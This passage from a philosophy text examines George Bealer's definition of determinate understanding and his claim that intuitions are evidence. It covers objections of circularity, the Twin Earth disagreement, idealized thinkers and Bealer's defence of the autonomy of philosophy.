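These replies protect the definition, but they make it hard to test. Bealer counts a mode of understanding as determinate only if it is correct for every possible thinker who has it. If Vanna understood "and" in the same mode as everyone else, her stable error would show that nobody in that mode possesses the concept determinately. Bealer therefore has to say that her mode is different. If his only reason is that her verdicts differ, no imaginable case could count against him. He needs some further difference in how she understands the word, and his definition does not supply one.

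### Healthy patients with colds

Bealer relies on the intuition that XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, would not be water, but some actual philosophers report no such intuition. He first sets aside disagreements that are only apparent. For example, many people say that water could have turned out not to be H2O. This is true, and compatible with his view, if it means only that people whose situation seemed the same from the inside could have been surrounded by a different liquid. To avoid this ambiguity, Bealer asks whether it is contingent that water contains hydrogen, because he thinks "contingent" has no such second sense.

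Bealer imagines that Putnam has the intuition that XYZ is not water, while Rudolf Carnap, another eminent philosopher of science, has the intuition that it is. One of them must be wrong. Stephen Yablo had suggested that such errors come from mistaken beliefs about how chemical facts bear on what is possible. Bealer thinks this explanation is incomplete, because people usually base such beliefs on intuitions about particular cases. Some of these intuitions must also be false, and it would be circular to blame them on the same beliefs.

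Bealer also finds it implausible that Carnap simply misunderstands an everyday concept like that of water. He suggests that Carnap fully understands it but is suffering from a local misunderstanding, like the lapse Bealer's student had about −3. He compares Carnap to a patient who has a cold at his annual check-up but still gets a clean bill of health, because his body will get rid of the cold by itself. Carnap's theories disrupt his grasp of the concept, so he takes water to be whatever looks and behaves like water. But he too could recover by himself, without any new scientific information.

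Bealer suggests that the recovery might begin with another Twin Earth, where the stones that look like diamonds are cubic zirconia, the cheap material of fake diamonds. He doubts that even Carnap would have had the intuition that those stones were diamonds. If Carnap did not, he would have to explain why composition matters for diamonds and not for water. Bealer is confident that, with enough time and cases, Carnap would come to agree with Putnam. Bealer also allows for lapses of omission, so someone with no intuition either way about Twin Earth might also fully understand the concept.

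The student did recover, but Bealer only predicts that Carnap would. Carnap could make the same prediction about Putnam, and say that Putnam's theories had disrupted his grasp of an ordinary word. Many people would have sided with Carnap, since Bealer says that, before Putnam and Saul Kripke, just about everyone had the intuition that it is contingent whether puddles of water contain hydrogen. On Bealer's diagnosis, nearly everyone who had ever considered the question had the same disruption, and most of them never recovered. He can reply that "local" means only that recovery is possible in principle, and he does warn that it may be long and hard, but the comparison with a cold is then much less reassuring.

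Bealer cautions that philosophers should not treat a conclusion as final until they have made sure they are not suffering from such a lapse themselves. He thinks these lapses are everywhere in philosophy, especially in ethics.

### Telling the explanations apart

Three explanations are possible when a speaker persistently rejects what others accept. The table shows what we would expect if each were true.

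| Explanation | Is her claim false? | If she only thinks harder | If others correct her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She misunderstands the shared concept | Yes | She does not correct it | She may give it up, as Burge's patient does |
| She understands a different concept | Not as she means it | She keeps it | She keeps it, but may choose another word |
| She fully understands the shared concept but has a false intuition | Yes | She could correct it | She could have managed without them |

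Reflection alone cannot distinguish someone who misunderstands our concept from someone who understands a different one, since both may go on saying the same thing forever. Burge's patient gave up his claim when his doctor corrected him, so he was evidently trying to talk about arthritis. Peter and Vanna already know what everyone else says and are not persuaded. They insist that they mean what other people mean, which is some evidence that they share our concept. But a person can be mistaken about this, like someone who means to use "and" in the ordinary way but always uses it for "or".

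We might learn more from Vanna's behavior than from what she says. Suppose someone she trusts tells her that the box is red and the book is blue, then asks her to find something red. If she goes straight to the box, she still treats "and" as we do, and her claim that the inference is worthless is probably a false theory about a concept she shares with us. If she has no idea where to look, and generally behaves this way, Boghossian's suggestion that she has a different concept becomes much more plausible. Williamson does not say in his story which she would do.

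Introducing two new words might help show whether Putnam and Carnap share a concept of water. One would apply to anything with the same composition as the liquid in our rivers, and the other to anything that looks and behaves like it. They could agree about which word applied to XYZ. If they then had nothing left to argue about, they had probably been using "water" for different concepts. If they still disagreed about whether XYZ was water, that would suggest they shared a concept and one of them was wrong about it. The test is imperfect, because they might only be arguing about which of the two concepts most English speakers express by "water".

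The clearest evidence that someone fully understood a concept despite a false intuition is that she later corrects the intuition without help. Failing to correct it proves much less, because Bealer's definition allows for improvements that no human has ever had. Carnap might have needed another year, or a better mind than anyone's, to see that Putnam was right, or Putnam might have needed the same to see that he himself was wrong.

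## Whether the definition is circular

Bealer would say that Vanna makes mistakes about "and" because she does not fully understand it. If asked how he knew this, he would point to her mistakes. This sounds circular, but the complaint could mean several things. The definition of full understanding might use the notion it defines. The appeal to understanding might fail to explain why intuitions are reliable. People might have to know which intuitions are true before they could tell who understands. Or the case for the definition might rest on intuitions that nobody has yet shown to be trustworthy. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others.

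### Defining understanding without presupposing it

Bealer finds a circularity problem in his own simplest draft of the definition, which says that someone fully understands a concept if and only if her intuitions about every test case would be correct in very good cognitive conditions. The woman with the journal could understand "multigon" perfectly and still fail this test, because she misunderstands the concept of a triangle. The obvious repair is to require that she fully understand every other concept in the question, but then the definition of full understanding would be circular, because it would mention full understanding.

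Philosophers of mind faced the same difficulty with belief and desire. Believing that it is raining is, roughly, being in a state that makes a person take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. Wanting to stay dry is, roughly, being in a state that makes her take an umbrella if she believes that it is raining. Each definition relies on the other. The solution is a functional definition, which defines both states at once by what they do. It replaces the two psychological terms with letters and says that there is exactly one pair of states, B and D, such that:

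- seeing drops on the window usually causes B
- remembering what it is like to be soaked usually causes D
- B and D together usually cause a person to take an umbrella, and neither does so alone

Believing that it is raining is then being in state B, and wanting to stay dry is being in state D. The definition doesn't use the notions of belief and desire. A serious version would need many more lines, including some that treat the two states differently, because the last line alone doesn't determine which letter stands for the belief.

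Bealer makes a similar substitution, writing "understands in mode m" where the repaired draft mentioned full understanding. He applies this to the whole question, so it covers triangles as well as multigons. In his reply to critics, he says he quantifies over "natural modes of understanding, including determinateness itself". That is, he considers all the natural ways of understanding a proposition and picks out the one with the properties he has listed.

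The woman's wrong answer about triangles is then no longer a counterexample, because she does not understand the whole question in mode m. She still determinately possesses the concept of a multigon if she determinately understands some other proposition that contains it.

Restatements of the definition can easily lose this advantage. In *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)*, Berker's summary of a priori stability requires that the thinker "determinately understands" the test proposition throughout. That wording would make the definition circular. Bealer's own wording requires only that the thinker keep understanding the proposition in mode m, whatever m is.

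Bealer's definition might still seem circular because full understanding is one of the modes of understanding it covers. "The tallest person in the room" also picks someone out by reference to a group that includes that person, and this is harmless because the people are there whether or not anyone describes them. Bealer similarly supposes that there are facts about how people understand things before anyone defines full understanding. When Kim questioned this realism, Bealer answered that his definition requires very little of it. He needs to use ordinary talk of what is possible and to generalize about concepts, propositions and modes of understanding. He can leave open how such talk should ultimately be interpreted, as long as his statements come out true or false as they intuitively should.

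The original problem returns in one place, the requirement that a stable verdict survive every enlargement of the thinker's conceptual repertory. As Bealer words it, she must keep her mode of understanding only for the test proposition, and not for the concepts she adds. The woman who coined "multigon" might acquire the concept of a star-shaped figure, misunderstand it, and abandon a correct verdict about multigons because of her mistaken intuitions about stars. If misunderstood additions count as enlargements, hardly any verdict will be stable. If Bealer excludes them by requiring full understanding, the definition is circular again. But he can use the same device as before and require her to understand in mode m every question she considers.

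### What the word "natural" does

This answer depends on what counts as a mode of understanding. If any condition a philosopher could describe counted, the definition would be trivial. For example, we could say that a person "luckily understands" a proposition if he has some attitude toward it, however poorly he grasps it, and any stable verdict he could reach about it would be true. Lucky understanding satisfies correctness by definition, and we could build in Bealer's other requirements the same way.

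Burge's patient has a lucky understanding of the proposition that arthritis can occur in the wrist, since reflection would lead him to the truth about wrists. If lucky understanding were a kind of determinate understanding, he would determinately understand a proposition about arthritis. He would therefore possess the concept of arthritis determinately while still thinking that he had arthritis in his thigh.

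Some artificial modes of understanding would not threaten the definition. People who fully understand a proposition while wearing a hat meet all of Bealer's requirements, and he could treat this as an artificial variety of full understanding. His final definition already allows for varieties, because it identifies determinateness with the general kind they all belong to. But if lucky understanding were one of these varieties, the general kind would include Burge's patient. Bealer therefore says in a footnote that the varieties must be natural too.

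Bealer contrasts natural relations with "Cambridge" ones. A woman undergoes a mere Cambridge change, for example, when her son grows taller than her, because something new becomes true of her without anything happening to her. Bealer assumes that belief and desire are natural relations, and asks readers to accept that the ordinary ways of possessing a concept are too. His definition of understanding does not include a definition of "natural".

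Leaving a word undefined does not make a definition circular. Bealer makes this point about another distinction, between ordinary property-identities and contrived ones such as the identity of being a tomato with being a tomato while God exists. He is willing to take the notion of a contrived identity as basic because it does not presuppose the notion of determinate understanding and because nearly every philosopher eventually needs some such distinction. The same defense works for "natural". Philosophers use a similar distinction, which has nothing to do with understanding, to separate green from "grue", an invented color word that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue.

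The defense would fail if the only reason to reject lucky understanding were that it is not a genuine way to understand something. A better reason is that it can group together unrelated ways of thinking. A rheumatologist and Burge's patient both luckily understand the proposition about wrists, and so might a child who has picked up the word "arthritis" from a grandparent. One can see, without a theory of full understanding, that their ways of thinking about arthritis may have nothing in common except that they would lead to the truth in this case.

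The restriction to natural modes commits Bealer to the substantial assumption that full understanding is itself natural. A botanist's grasp of elms and a logician's grasp of "and" would have to share something beyond the fact that both lead to the truth. If they do not, the restriction excludes full understanding too, and the definition picks out nothing. Sosa and Orlando both doubted that a general account of concept possession is possible. Bealer replied that we have a general notion of it, and that it would be mysterious if nobody could explain what it amounts to. But we also have a general notion of a weed, although weeds are united by the fact that gardeners don't want them rather than by any botanical property.

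The restriction also bears on Vanna's case, since a mode of understanding "and" that differed from everyone else's only in its wrong verdicts would be as artificial as lucky understanding. So the definition implies that wherever stable verdicts differ in this way, a natural difference in understanding explains why, and that claim could be false.

### Opium and understanding

Bealer explains why intuitions are reliable by appealing to understanding, and then defines understanding partly by the reliability of intuitions. He reports that critics often object that this only redescribes what it is supposed to explain. A medical candidate in Molière's last play makes the same mistake when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

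Bealer cites Boghossian as an example, but the comparison with opium is Bealer's own. In *Knowledge of Logic* (2001), Boghossian asks how anyone could be justified in believing that modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood. One traditional answer is that we have a faculty, similar to perception, that shows us such things directly. Boghossian objects that nobody has said what this faculty is or how it produces knowledge. The word "intuition", he writes, "seems like a name for the mystery we are addressing".

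Bealer does not believe in such a faculty either. He offers his account as a simpler alternative to Kurt Gödel's view that mathematical intuition resembles perception. In *Virtuous intuitions*, Boghossian (2009) later explained that his target had been quasi-perceptual glimpses of what is necessary. He sees no need for that "spooky picture" if intuitions are intellectual seemings, especially if they are part of what it is to possess a concept. But Boghossian thinks philosophers still have to explain how merely understanding a proposition can justify believing it, so his change of mind does not settle the complaint about opium.

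Bealer replies that necessary facts call for a different kind of explanation from contingent ones. Opium causes sleep because it contains morphine, which acts on the brain, and the candidate should have looked for an explanation of that sort. But if someone asks why a widow must have been married, the right answer is that having been married is part of what it is to be a widow, and this answer needs no mechanism. Similarly, Bealer thinks intuitions have a necessary tie to the truth because such a tie is part of what it is to understand a concept.

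This explains well why people who fully understand a concept must have reliable intuitions about it, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of a particular person's reliability. If we ask why one woman's intuitions about knowledge are usually true, the answer that she fully understands the concept rules out luck and a special faculty of perception, but it doesn't tell us how she came to understand the concept or what about her thinking leads her to the truth.

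Bealer leaves room for a fuller answer when he calls determinateness the "categorical base" of the possibility of true intuitions. A categorical base is the underlying condition that gives something a power, such as the molecular arrangement that makes a glass fragile. A chemist can describe that arrangement without mentioning breakage, but Bealer identifies the base only by the intuitions it makes possible. Peacocke's account of "and" comes closer to the chemist's description, since it derives the truth table from particular steps of reasoning.

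Another way to explain the tie would be to make the truth depend on our judgments. On some views of color, being red consists in looking red to normal people in good light, so normal people could not be generally wrong about what is red. Someone might similarly suggest that being a multigon consists in seeming to be one to people who fully understand the concept. As Bealer points out, this suggestion already uses the notion of full understanding, so it would need a definition like his before it could explain anything.

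### Intelligence and understanding together

In Bealer's explanation, full understanding guarantees correct intuitions only in good cognitive conditions, and above all in someone who is intelligent enough. But part of being intelligent is getting such questions right when one understands them. Bealer accepts this. He thinks intelligence and understanding have complementary roles, as belief and desire do, and can be defined together. He adds that if this made his explanation viciously circular, the same objection would defeat other functional definitions, which he thinks are plainly legitimate.

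The comparison also shows that such a definition needs a way to tell failures of understanding from failures of intelligence. If all we knew was that the two together produced correct answers, we could blame any wrong answer on either. But intelligence affects a person's thinking on many subjects, whereas understanding belongs to particular concepts. Suppose that two people answer difficult questions about arthritis, contracts and prime numbers. The first makes mistakes only about arthritis, even when rested and alert, and so probably misunderstands that concept. The second makes mistakes on all three subjects late at night but none the next morning, so poor cognitive conditions probably caused the mistakes.

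This works less well for the imaginary thinkers on whom the definition depends. Kim and Orlando suggested that someone might still have no intuition about a question however much her mind improved. Bealer answers that such a person would not determinately possess the concepts involved, since nothing else could explain why she had no intuition. Her failure on one subject when she succeeds on all the others does suggest that she lacks understanding. But perhaps some questions have answers that no amount of intelligence and understanding would reveal. Bealer calls that an unexplained mystery, which is a reason to prefer his diagnosis but does not prove that he is right.

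Bealer is more cautious when he introduces his examples in 2004. He allows that a thinker's intuitions might fail to track the truth because of poor understanding, poor cognitive conditions, or some other factor, "perhaps presently unforeseeable". This makes his claim about the examples almost impossible to refute, because a critic can never rule out factors that nobody has thought of. His final definition omits this last possibility, so a stable error by an ideal thinker would have to count against either her understanding or the definition.

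### Finding out who understands

Even a good definition of understanding might be useless for finding out who understands. Berker, in *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)*, says that Bealer's argument is worryingly close to the following reasoning. Our intuitions about moral permissibility are evidence if and only if they are reliable, and they are reliable if and only if we fully understand moral permissibility. Someone who wondered whether to trust those intuitions would learn that she could trust them if she fully understood the concept. But if the only sign of full understanding is that one's intuitions are true, she would already need to know whether her intuitions were true to find out whether she fully understood it.

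Bealer does not quite hold either link in this chain. He requires intuition as a whole to be tied to the truth, but not to be reliable on each subject separately. Burge's patient can therefore have misleading evidence that arthritis occurs in the thigh. Reliability does not require full understanding either, since the same patient is right about wrists and fingers. So people may treat their intuitions as evidence without first showing that they understand the concepts. Bealer thinks this is our normal practice, and that we treat the senses the same way unless we have a special reason for doubt.

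But Berker is right that Bealer's theory vindicates people's current intuitions only if they already possess the relevant concepts determinately. The guarantee that comes from understanding covers only people who fully understand their concepts, whereas modal reliabilism makes a claim about anyone in good enough cognitive conditions. A person might be brilliant and attentive and still misunderstand most of the concepts she uses. Bealer denies that such failures could be the norm, but his definition of understanding doesn't give him a reason to. He could include understanding among the good cognitive conditions, but then Berker's chain would come much closer to describing his view.

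Bealer hopes that people can apply his definition to themselves. He says he chose the test propositions partly because they are easy to identify, so that we would know what to do if we wanted to establish our own determinate understanding. A woman who wondered whether she fully understood the concept of permissibility could collect proposals of the form "being permissible is being A", test them against cases, and see whether her verdicts became stable. If they never did, she would have some evidence that her understanding was incomplete. But stable verdicts would not show that she was free of error, because Burge's patient could also reach a stable verdict about the thigh.

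To check her verdicts about permissibility for errors, she would have to compare them with the truth, which she cannot look up in a dictionary. Boghossian raises a similar problem for the idea that some beliefs are justified because they are self-evident. He says nobody has found a criterion that separates self-evident propositions from those, such as Euclid's parallel postulate, that merely seemed self-evident to many people for a very long time.

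This does not make the definition false. A counterfeit banknote is correctly defined as one that the issuing bank did not print, although this definition doesn't help a cashier spot one. The cashier looks for a watermark. Similarly, we might look for signs of understanding, such as whether a person corrects her own mistakes or handles unfamiliar cases without help. These signs are fallible, but we can often use them without knowing the answer to the question we most want to settle. They are ordinary evidence, however, and we could have relied on them before Bealer offered his definition. Anyone who hoped that the definition would identify the people whose intuitions deserve trust still faces Berker's objection.

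### The intuitions behind the definition

Bealer says that his analysis is "guided, and justified, by our intuitions about various examples". He expects us to have the intuition that if the woman with the journal fully understood "multigon", she would be right about triangles. Berker objects that even if people will someday possess the central concepts of philosophy determinately, Bealer needs to possess some of them now. If his present grasp of the concept of evidence or of understanding is faulty, his intuitions about these examples may be false, and so may the theory he builds on them.

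How bad the circularity is depends on its kind. Boghossian distinguishes grossly circular arguments, whose conclusions are among their premises, from rule-circular arguments, which use a rule of inference to defend that same rule. One rule-circular defense of modus ponens supposes that A and "if A then B" are both true. According to the truth table for "if", if both are true, then B is true. The argument then has to use modus ponens to conclude that B is true.

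Boghossian thinks that a rule-circular argument can justify its conclusion. One reason is that such an argument can fail, since not every rule supports itself, whereas a grossly circular argument always succeeds. He also argues that a ban on rule-circular arguments would leave no justification for logic. Quine wanted to choose a logic by asking which combination of logic and scientific theory best predicts our observations. But a person needs logic to make that comparison, so the ban would also rule out Quine's empirical defense.

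Bealer's argument resembles a rule-circular one. He doesn't assume as a premise that intuitions are reliable, but he uses intuition to judge cases, such as the woman and her journal or the logician and his notes, and concludes from them that intuition has a necessary tie to the truth. The argument could have failed, because it might have seemed to us that the woman could understand "multigon" perfectly and still be wrong about triangles forever, however much her mind improved. Some philosophers have a similar reaction to Williamson's description of Vanna.

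A bad method can also support itself. In an example Boghossian takes from Marcus Giaquinto, a rule lets people infer "All snow is white" from any statement. Suppose that grass is green. Then, by the rule, all snow is white. So if grass is green, all snow is white. Since the same reasoning works for any statement, someone who used the rule could conclude that it never leads from truth to falsehood. Boghossian excludes such cases by accepting rule-circular support only for rules that help fix the meaning of a word. Modus ponens plausibly does this for "if", but the rule about snow is not part of the meaning of "all" or "snow".

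Bealer cannot simply adopt this restriction, because intuition is a source of evidence, not a rule for using a particular word. He could say that the capacity for true intuitions is part of understanding any concept, but that is the conclusion he is trying to support. In his reply to critics, he instead points out that he has independent arguments that intuitions are evidence, so he doesn't need the definition to start using them. But those arguments also appeal to intuitions about evidence, and Casullo's criticisms of them still apply.

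Boghossian concludes that some reasons are "non-suasive", meaning that they can justify a belief without being able to persuade someone who doubts it. He thinks this is true of our reasons for trusting basic logic, and probably of our reasons for believing in other minds and the external world. Bealer could say the same about his case for the definition. But the doubt he faces is much easier to maintain than doubt about basic logic, which nobody can argue for long without using. Williamson can argue at length, and rely on many judgments about particular cases, while denying that understanding guarantees anything about what a person will find true.

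Bealer also appeals to what the definition would explain. In the puzzle about following rules that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, the problem is to say what makes 1002 the correct answer to "1000 + 2" for someone who has only ever added smaller numbers. Bealer answers that anyone who understands the question and is in good enough cognitive conditions must have intuitions that settle it correctly. He also thinks the definition helps explain why experience is a source of evidence. He argues that if intellectual seemings are tied to the truth, we could hardly be mistaken about what seem on reflection to be the contents of our own experiences, such as a pain or the appearance of a cat on a mat. These explanations are advantages if the definition is correct, but they are unlikely to convince someone who rejects the examples, since each assumes the tie to the truth that the examples are supposed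 to establish.

Berker's demand is still somewhat too strong. A person with an imperfect grasp of understanding could be right about clear cases, just as Burge's patient is right about his wrists, and Bealer expects his analysis to need refinement. But it is hard to know whether the woman with the journal is a clear case. Bealer's definition is a property-identity, stating that determinateness is the mode of understanding with certain properties. If it is true, and if the concept of understanding does not depend on the environment, then anyone who determinately understood the definition could in principle confirm it by reflection. Bealer and his critics have reflected on it and still disagree. By the definition's own standard, some of them may not fully understand what understanding is, or they may all understand it and need to think longer. So although the definition does not presuppose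 the notion it defines, Bealer cannot use it to show that the intuitions behind it come from full understanding.

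## From ideal thinkers to actual ones

Bealer's definition depends on what thinkers could settle in much better conditions than their own. The remaining problem is how those conditions bear on the intuitions people have now.

### How far Bealer idealizes

Bealer allows a thinker to be as intelligent as is metaphysically possible, and leaves open whether that includes infinite intelligence. If it does, he expects that no finite set of rules could generate an infinitely intelligent thinker's best theory. That theory would still have to be consistent, explain her intuitions, and posit no more things than necessary.

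Bealer also sets aside limits from the laws of nature. He imagines a tribe whose only language is the notation that his logician used in private, including the formula with two possible meanings. In one version of the story, the members lack the concepts to ask which meaning it has, but they answer correctly once they acquire them. In another, they fall asleep whenever anyone tries to teach them these concepts, until drugs or surgery improve their minds. In the last version, any change that might let them consider the question sends them into an irreversible coma and kills them, and a law of nature guarantees the same for everyone else in their world. Bealer thinks they may still fully understand the formula.

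The same goes for the woman who coined "chromic", if a law of nature prevents her from seeing gray. A counterpart of hers need only be able to see gray and judge correctly whether it is chromic. Because a counterpart's whole community has to seem the same from the inside as the original person's community, someone on Twin Earth can be a counterpart of someone on Earth. But Burge's patient has no counterpart in the community where doctors apply "arthritis" to other ailments, since people there could notice the difference by asking a doctor.

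Bealer needs these allowances because understanding a concept doesn't require being able to answer every question about it. Someone can understand multiplication even though no human could multiply a pair of trillion-digit numbers by hand. If the definition depended on what humans can do, understanding would depend on lifespan and memory.

In the tribe's case, we know that the better conditions are possible because we are in them ourselves. Bealer considers this an accident of the example and says it would be "a preposterous form of anthropocentrism" to expect it in general. That seems right, but it also means his examples are unusually favorable to him. We can consider the tribe's question and see that it has an answer, but we can only extrapolate to questions that are beyond every human being.

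### Questions that no thinker could settle

Kim and Orlando imagined a thinker who never has an intuition about some question, however much her mind improves. Her case is a reason to doubt that this extrapolation is safe. Bealer thinks she lacks full understanding, and he supports this by saying that the range of people's intuitions grows with their intelligence. He also asks what relevant difference there could be between her and the logician.

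However, a range can grow forever and still leave something out, as the list 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on never includes 7. The two thinkers also plausibly differ. The logician's question is about his own notation, and Bealer assumes that its grammar already determines the answer. But it is less clear that anything in a mathematician's grasp of sets determines the answer to every question about infinite sets.

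The continuum hypothesis is a good test. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. That doesn't rule out an answer, since a better thinker might come to see that some further axiom is true. Bealer takes no position on whether this is possible. If it isn't, he is prepared to conclude that nobody completely understands sets or set membership. But in 1999, he included set membership in a list of concepts that some possible thinker could possess determinately, and said it would be "quite *ad hoc*" to deny this. If no possible thinker can settle the continuum hypothesis, he will have to take set membership off the list.

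### From a possible verdict to present evidence

Suppose it seems to someone that the driver who mistakes poodles for sheep does not know there is a sheep in the pasture. Suppose also that an ideal thinker would agree. It is not obvious why that agreement makes the person's own intuition evidence, since she is not an ideal thinker and cannot consult one.

Bealer answers that whether an intuition is evidence depends on its source. Intuition is a basic source of evidence because thinkers in good enough conditions would build mostly correct theories from it. An actual thinker's intuition comes from that source, so it is evidence even if her own conditions are worse. Bealer adds that intuitions about what is possible or necessary are fallible but still count as evidence, because further reflection could in principle expose and remove the errors.

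She can conclude from this that her intuition has some evidential weight, but not how much. If she had an uncalibrated thermometer of a kind that is accurate once calibrated, the accuracy of the calibrated ones would give her little reason to trust its reading. She would need to know how far off it was likely to be.

In *Bealer on the Autonomy of Philosophical and Scientific Knowledge*, Shaffer (2007) discusses a similar gap in Kant's ethics. Even if a fully rational being would do something, it does not follow that an imperfectly rational person ought to do it. A fully rational person could safely keep whisky in the house, but someone who would drink it all should not buy any. Shaffer proposes considering ideal versions of ourselves rather than just any ideal being. Bealer's counterparts meet this condition because they start from the same situation as the actual thinker. But once a counterpart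 has improved beyond recognition, her verdicts may be weak evidence of the actual thinker's reliability.

### The claim about elementary questions

Bealer claims that actual people approximate the required conditions when the question is elementary enough. He suggests elsewhere that a stable verdict might be easy to reach on a proposition such as that red is red. He also calls the overall reliability of people's elementary intuitions about concrete cases one of the most impressive general facts about human cognition.

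This claim would be trivial if "elementary" meant "likely to be answered correctly". It would be false if the word meant "short", because the principle that leads to the Liar paradox is short and compelling, and so is the description of the impossible barber. It might be better to define an elementary question as one about a concrete case that a person can keep in mind all at once. We could then test whether people answer such questions better when they are rested, have more time, or learn relevant new concepts. If their answers hardly changed, we would have some reason to think that further improvements would make little difference.

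Independent checks would provide better support. Someone who has the intuition that 7 is prime can try to arrange seven pebbles in equal rows, and will find that only one row of seven or seven rows of one will work. Nobody can check in this way whether the driver has knowledge. Success in arithmetic may be some reason to trust intuitions about knowledge, but only if the same abilities produce both kinds of intuition.

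Bealer says the work of psychologists such as Peter Wason, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tells us little about intuition in his sense. In Wason's best-known experiment, people see four cards marked, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards they need to turn over to test the claim that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would refute the claim, while nothing behind the 4 could. Most people overlook the 7, and many choose the 4.

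Bealer could say that these people are making hasty judgments and that nothing has really seemed true to them. That may be correct in many cases. But he needs a way to identify hasty judgments that doesn't depend on their being wrong. Otherwise, the remaining intuitions will be reliable only because he has removed the errors.

### Why unchanged verdicts are not enough

A thinker might hope to show that her verdict is stable by improving her mind and adding concepts step by step while checking whether the verdict changes. Write 1 when her best theory affirms a proposition and 0 when it denies it. Here are three possible histories:

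- 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and 1 forever after
- 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and 0 forever after
- 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, and so on, alternating forever

She reaches a stable verdict that the proposition is true in the first history, a stable verdict that it is false in the second, and no stable verdict in the third. But at the fifth stage, her record is the same in all three. A longer record would not remove the problem, because a verdict that has survived a million improvements could still change at the next one.

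Mathematics has real examples of such late reversals. If you put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the greatest number of regions you can make inside the circle is 1 for one point, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 as you add points. Someone who stopped at five points would probably conclude that the number always doubles, but with six points it is 31.

If a verdict has not changed, that is still some evidence that it is stable, especially if the new concepts and cases could easily have changed it. But all human thinkers fall within a narrow range of intelligence, and there may be no highest level. A proof can give stronger support, since someone who has tried every way of arranging seven pebbles can see why no further arrangement could change her mind about 7. Philosophers rarely have anything similar for a claim about knowledge or goodness.

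### Whether the two ties are the same

In *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)*, Berker doubts that full understanding provides the tie to the truth that Bealer's theory of evidence requires, but he does not develop the doubt. Comparing the two requirements shows why the doubt is serious.

The theory of evidence requires that there be a level of cognitive conditions at which thinkers would assess most of their intuitions correctly. The definition of understanding requires only that, for each suitable question, there be a level at and above which the thinker's answer is correct. That level can differ for every question, so there might be no level at which most answers are correct.

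Suppose a thinker fully understands an endless list of questions and could improve without limit. Her best theory answers question 1 correctly from level 1 onward, question 2 from level 2 onward, and so on. But as her mind improves, she also forms verdicts about new questions that are still too hard for her, and these verdicts are always wrong.

| Level | Questions on which she has a verdict | Right | Wrong |
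|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 to 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 100 | 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

She could eventually settle any question on the list correctly and permanently, as full understanding requires. Yet nine-tenths of her verdicts are wrong at every level, so her intuitions lack the tie to the truth that Bealer's theory of evidence requires.

Bealer could reply that such an intelligent thinker would notice her poor record and correct for it. This is plausible, but it is a claim about intelligence that doesn't follow from the definition of understanding. Without it or a similar claim, he cannot use the definition to explain why intuitions are evidence.

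### The autonomy of philosophy

Bealer (1996) uses his theory to defend the "autonomy" and "authority" of philosophy in relation to science. In the 1999 version, he extends both claims to logic and mathematics. Autonomy means that most of the answerable questions in these subjects could be answered without relying substantively on the empirical sciences. Authority means that where science answers the same questions, its support is no stronger than what these subjects could provide themselves.

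Bealer limits both claims to central theoretical questions and says they concern only what is possible, perhaps for creatures with better minds than ours. He allows these creatures to work in groups and use computers, as long as they have established a priori that the programs are sound. But he thinks we can also learn something about ourselves from autonomy, because we can approximate this kind of knowledge to the extent that we approximate the creatures' conditions.

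Bealer offers two largely independent arguments for autonomy. The first is that if intuition is a basic source of evidence, it must be possible for thinkers in good conditions to build mostly correct theories from it, and those theories would answer the central questions of philosophy. The second starts from concepts. Some possible thinker could determinately possess most of the central concepts of philosophy, and by Bealer's definition, she could settle the true property-identities that she determinately understands. To prove some of them, such as that being an equilateral triangle is being an equiangular triangle, she would need axioms of geometry. Bealer infers that her intuitions would also provide the axioms, and that these would cover the rest of a priori knowledge.

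A reader could accept Bealer's definition of determinate possession and still reject the argument from concepts. The argument also needs the premise that someone could possess the concepts of knowledge or goodness determinately, which doesn't follow from the definition. Bealer supports this premise by saying that such possession is intuitively possible and that denying this would be ad hoc. At that point in the paper, "determinate possession" means only understanding without errors or gaps. By the end, it implies that a thinker could settle every true identity about knowledge that she determinately understands. This is much less obviously possible, so readers who accepted the premise at the beginning have good reason to reconsider it.

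Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, objects to the notion of determinate possession itself. He considers the view, which he associates with Bealer and Michael Huemer, that moral intuitions make people directly aware of moral truths. On this view, intuitions about a moral property count as evidence if the thinker grasps the property determinately. But Sarch takes a determinate grasp to be one that guarantees true intuitions about particular cases in good conditions. The explanation is then that our intuitions have weight if we grasp the property in such a way that they have weight. He reports making the same argument against Bealer specifically, and he doubts that anyone can define a determinate grasp without this circularity.

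Sarch's good conditions require only that the person not be asleep, unconscious, drugged or similarly impaired. Many actual people meet these conditions, so a guarantee that their intuitions are reliable would be useful. But it would be false for hard questions, since a sober and attentive person can be mistaken about the barber. Bealer avoids this problem by allowing for unlimited improvement and by considering the thinker's best theory instead of her separate intuitions. Sarch's charge of triviality is then much weaker, because the definition no longer implies that someone who fully understands a concept has reliable intuitions now.

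Shaffer attacks the autonomy of philosophy on different grounds. He claims that many philosophical truths are contingent, whereas he reads Bealer as arguing that philosophical knowledge is mostly about necessary truths and scientific knowledge mostly about contingent ones, so the two need different methods. The usual objection to Bealer cites necessary truths that scientists discovered, such as that water is H2O, but Bealer sets these aside because he takes them to involve concepts that depend on the environment.

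Shaffer's main example is the closure principle, that if a person justifiably believes p, and justifiably believes that p implies q, then she justifiably believes q. Real people forget things and fail to notice implications, so Shaffer thinks philosophers are really asking whether someone with unlimited memory and computing power would conform to the principle. Even if she would, he says, this is not a necessary truth, because a thinker with those powers might exist for only a picosecond, or live in a world controlled by a demon, and so fail to conform. Shaffer finds similar claims about ideal agents throughout epistemology, ethics and decision theory. These claims contain words such as "believe" and "justify", which Bealer considers central to philosophy and independent of the environment.

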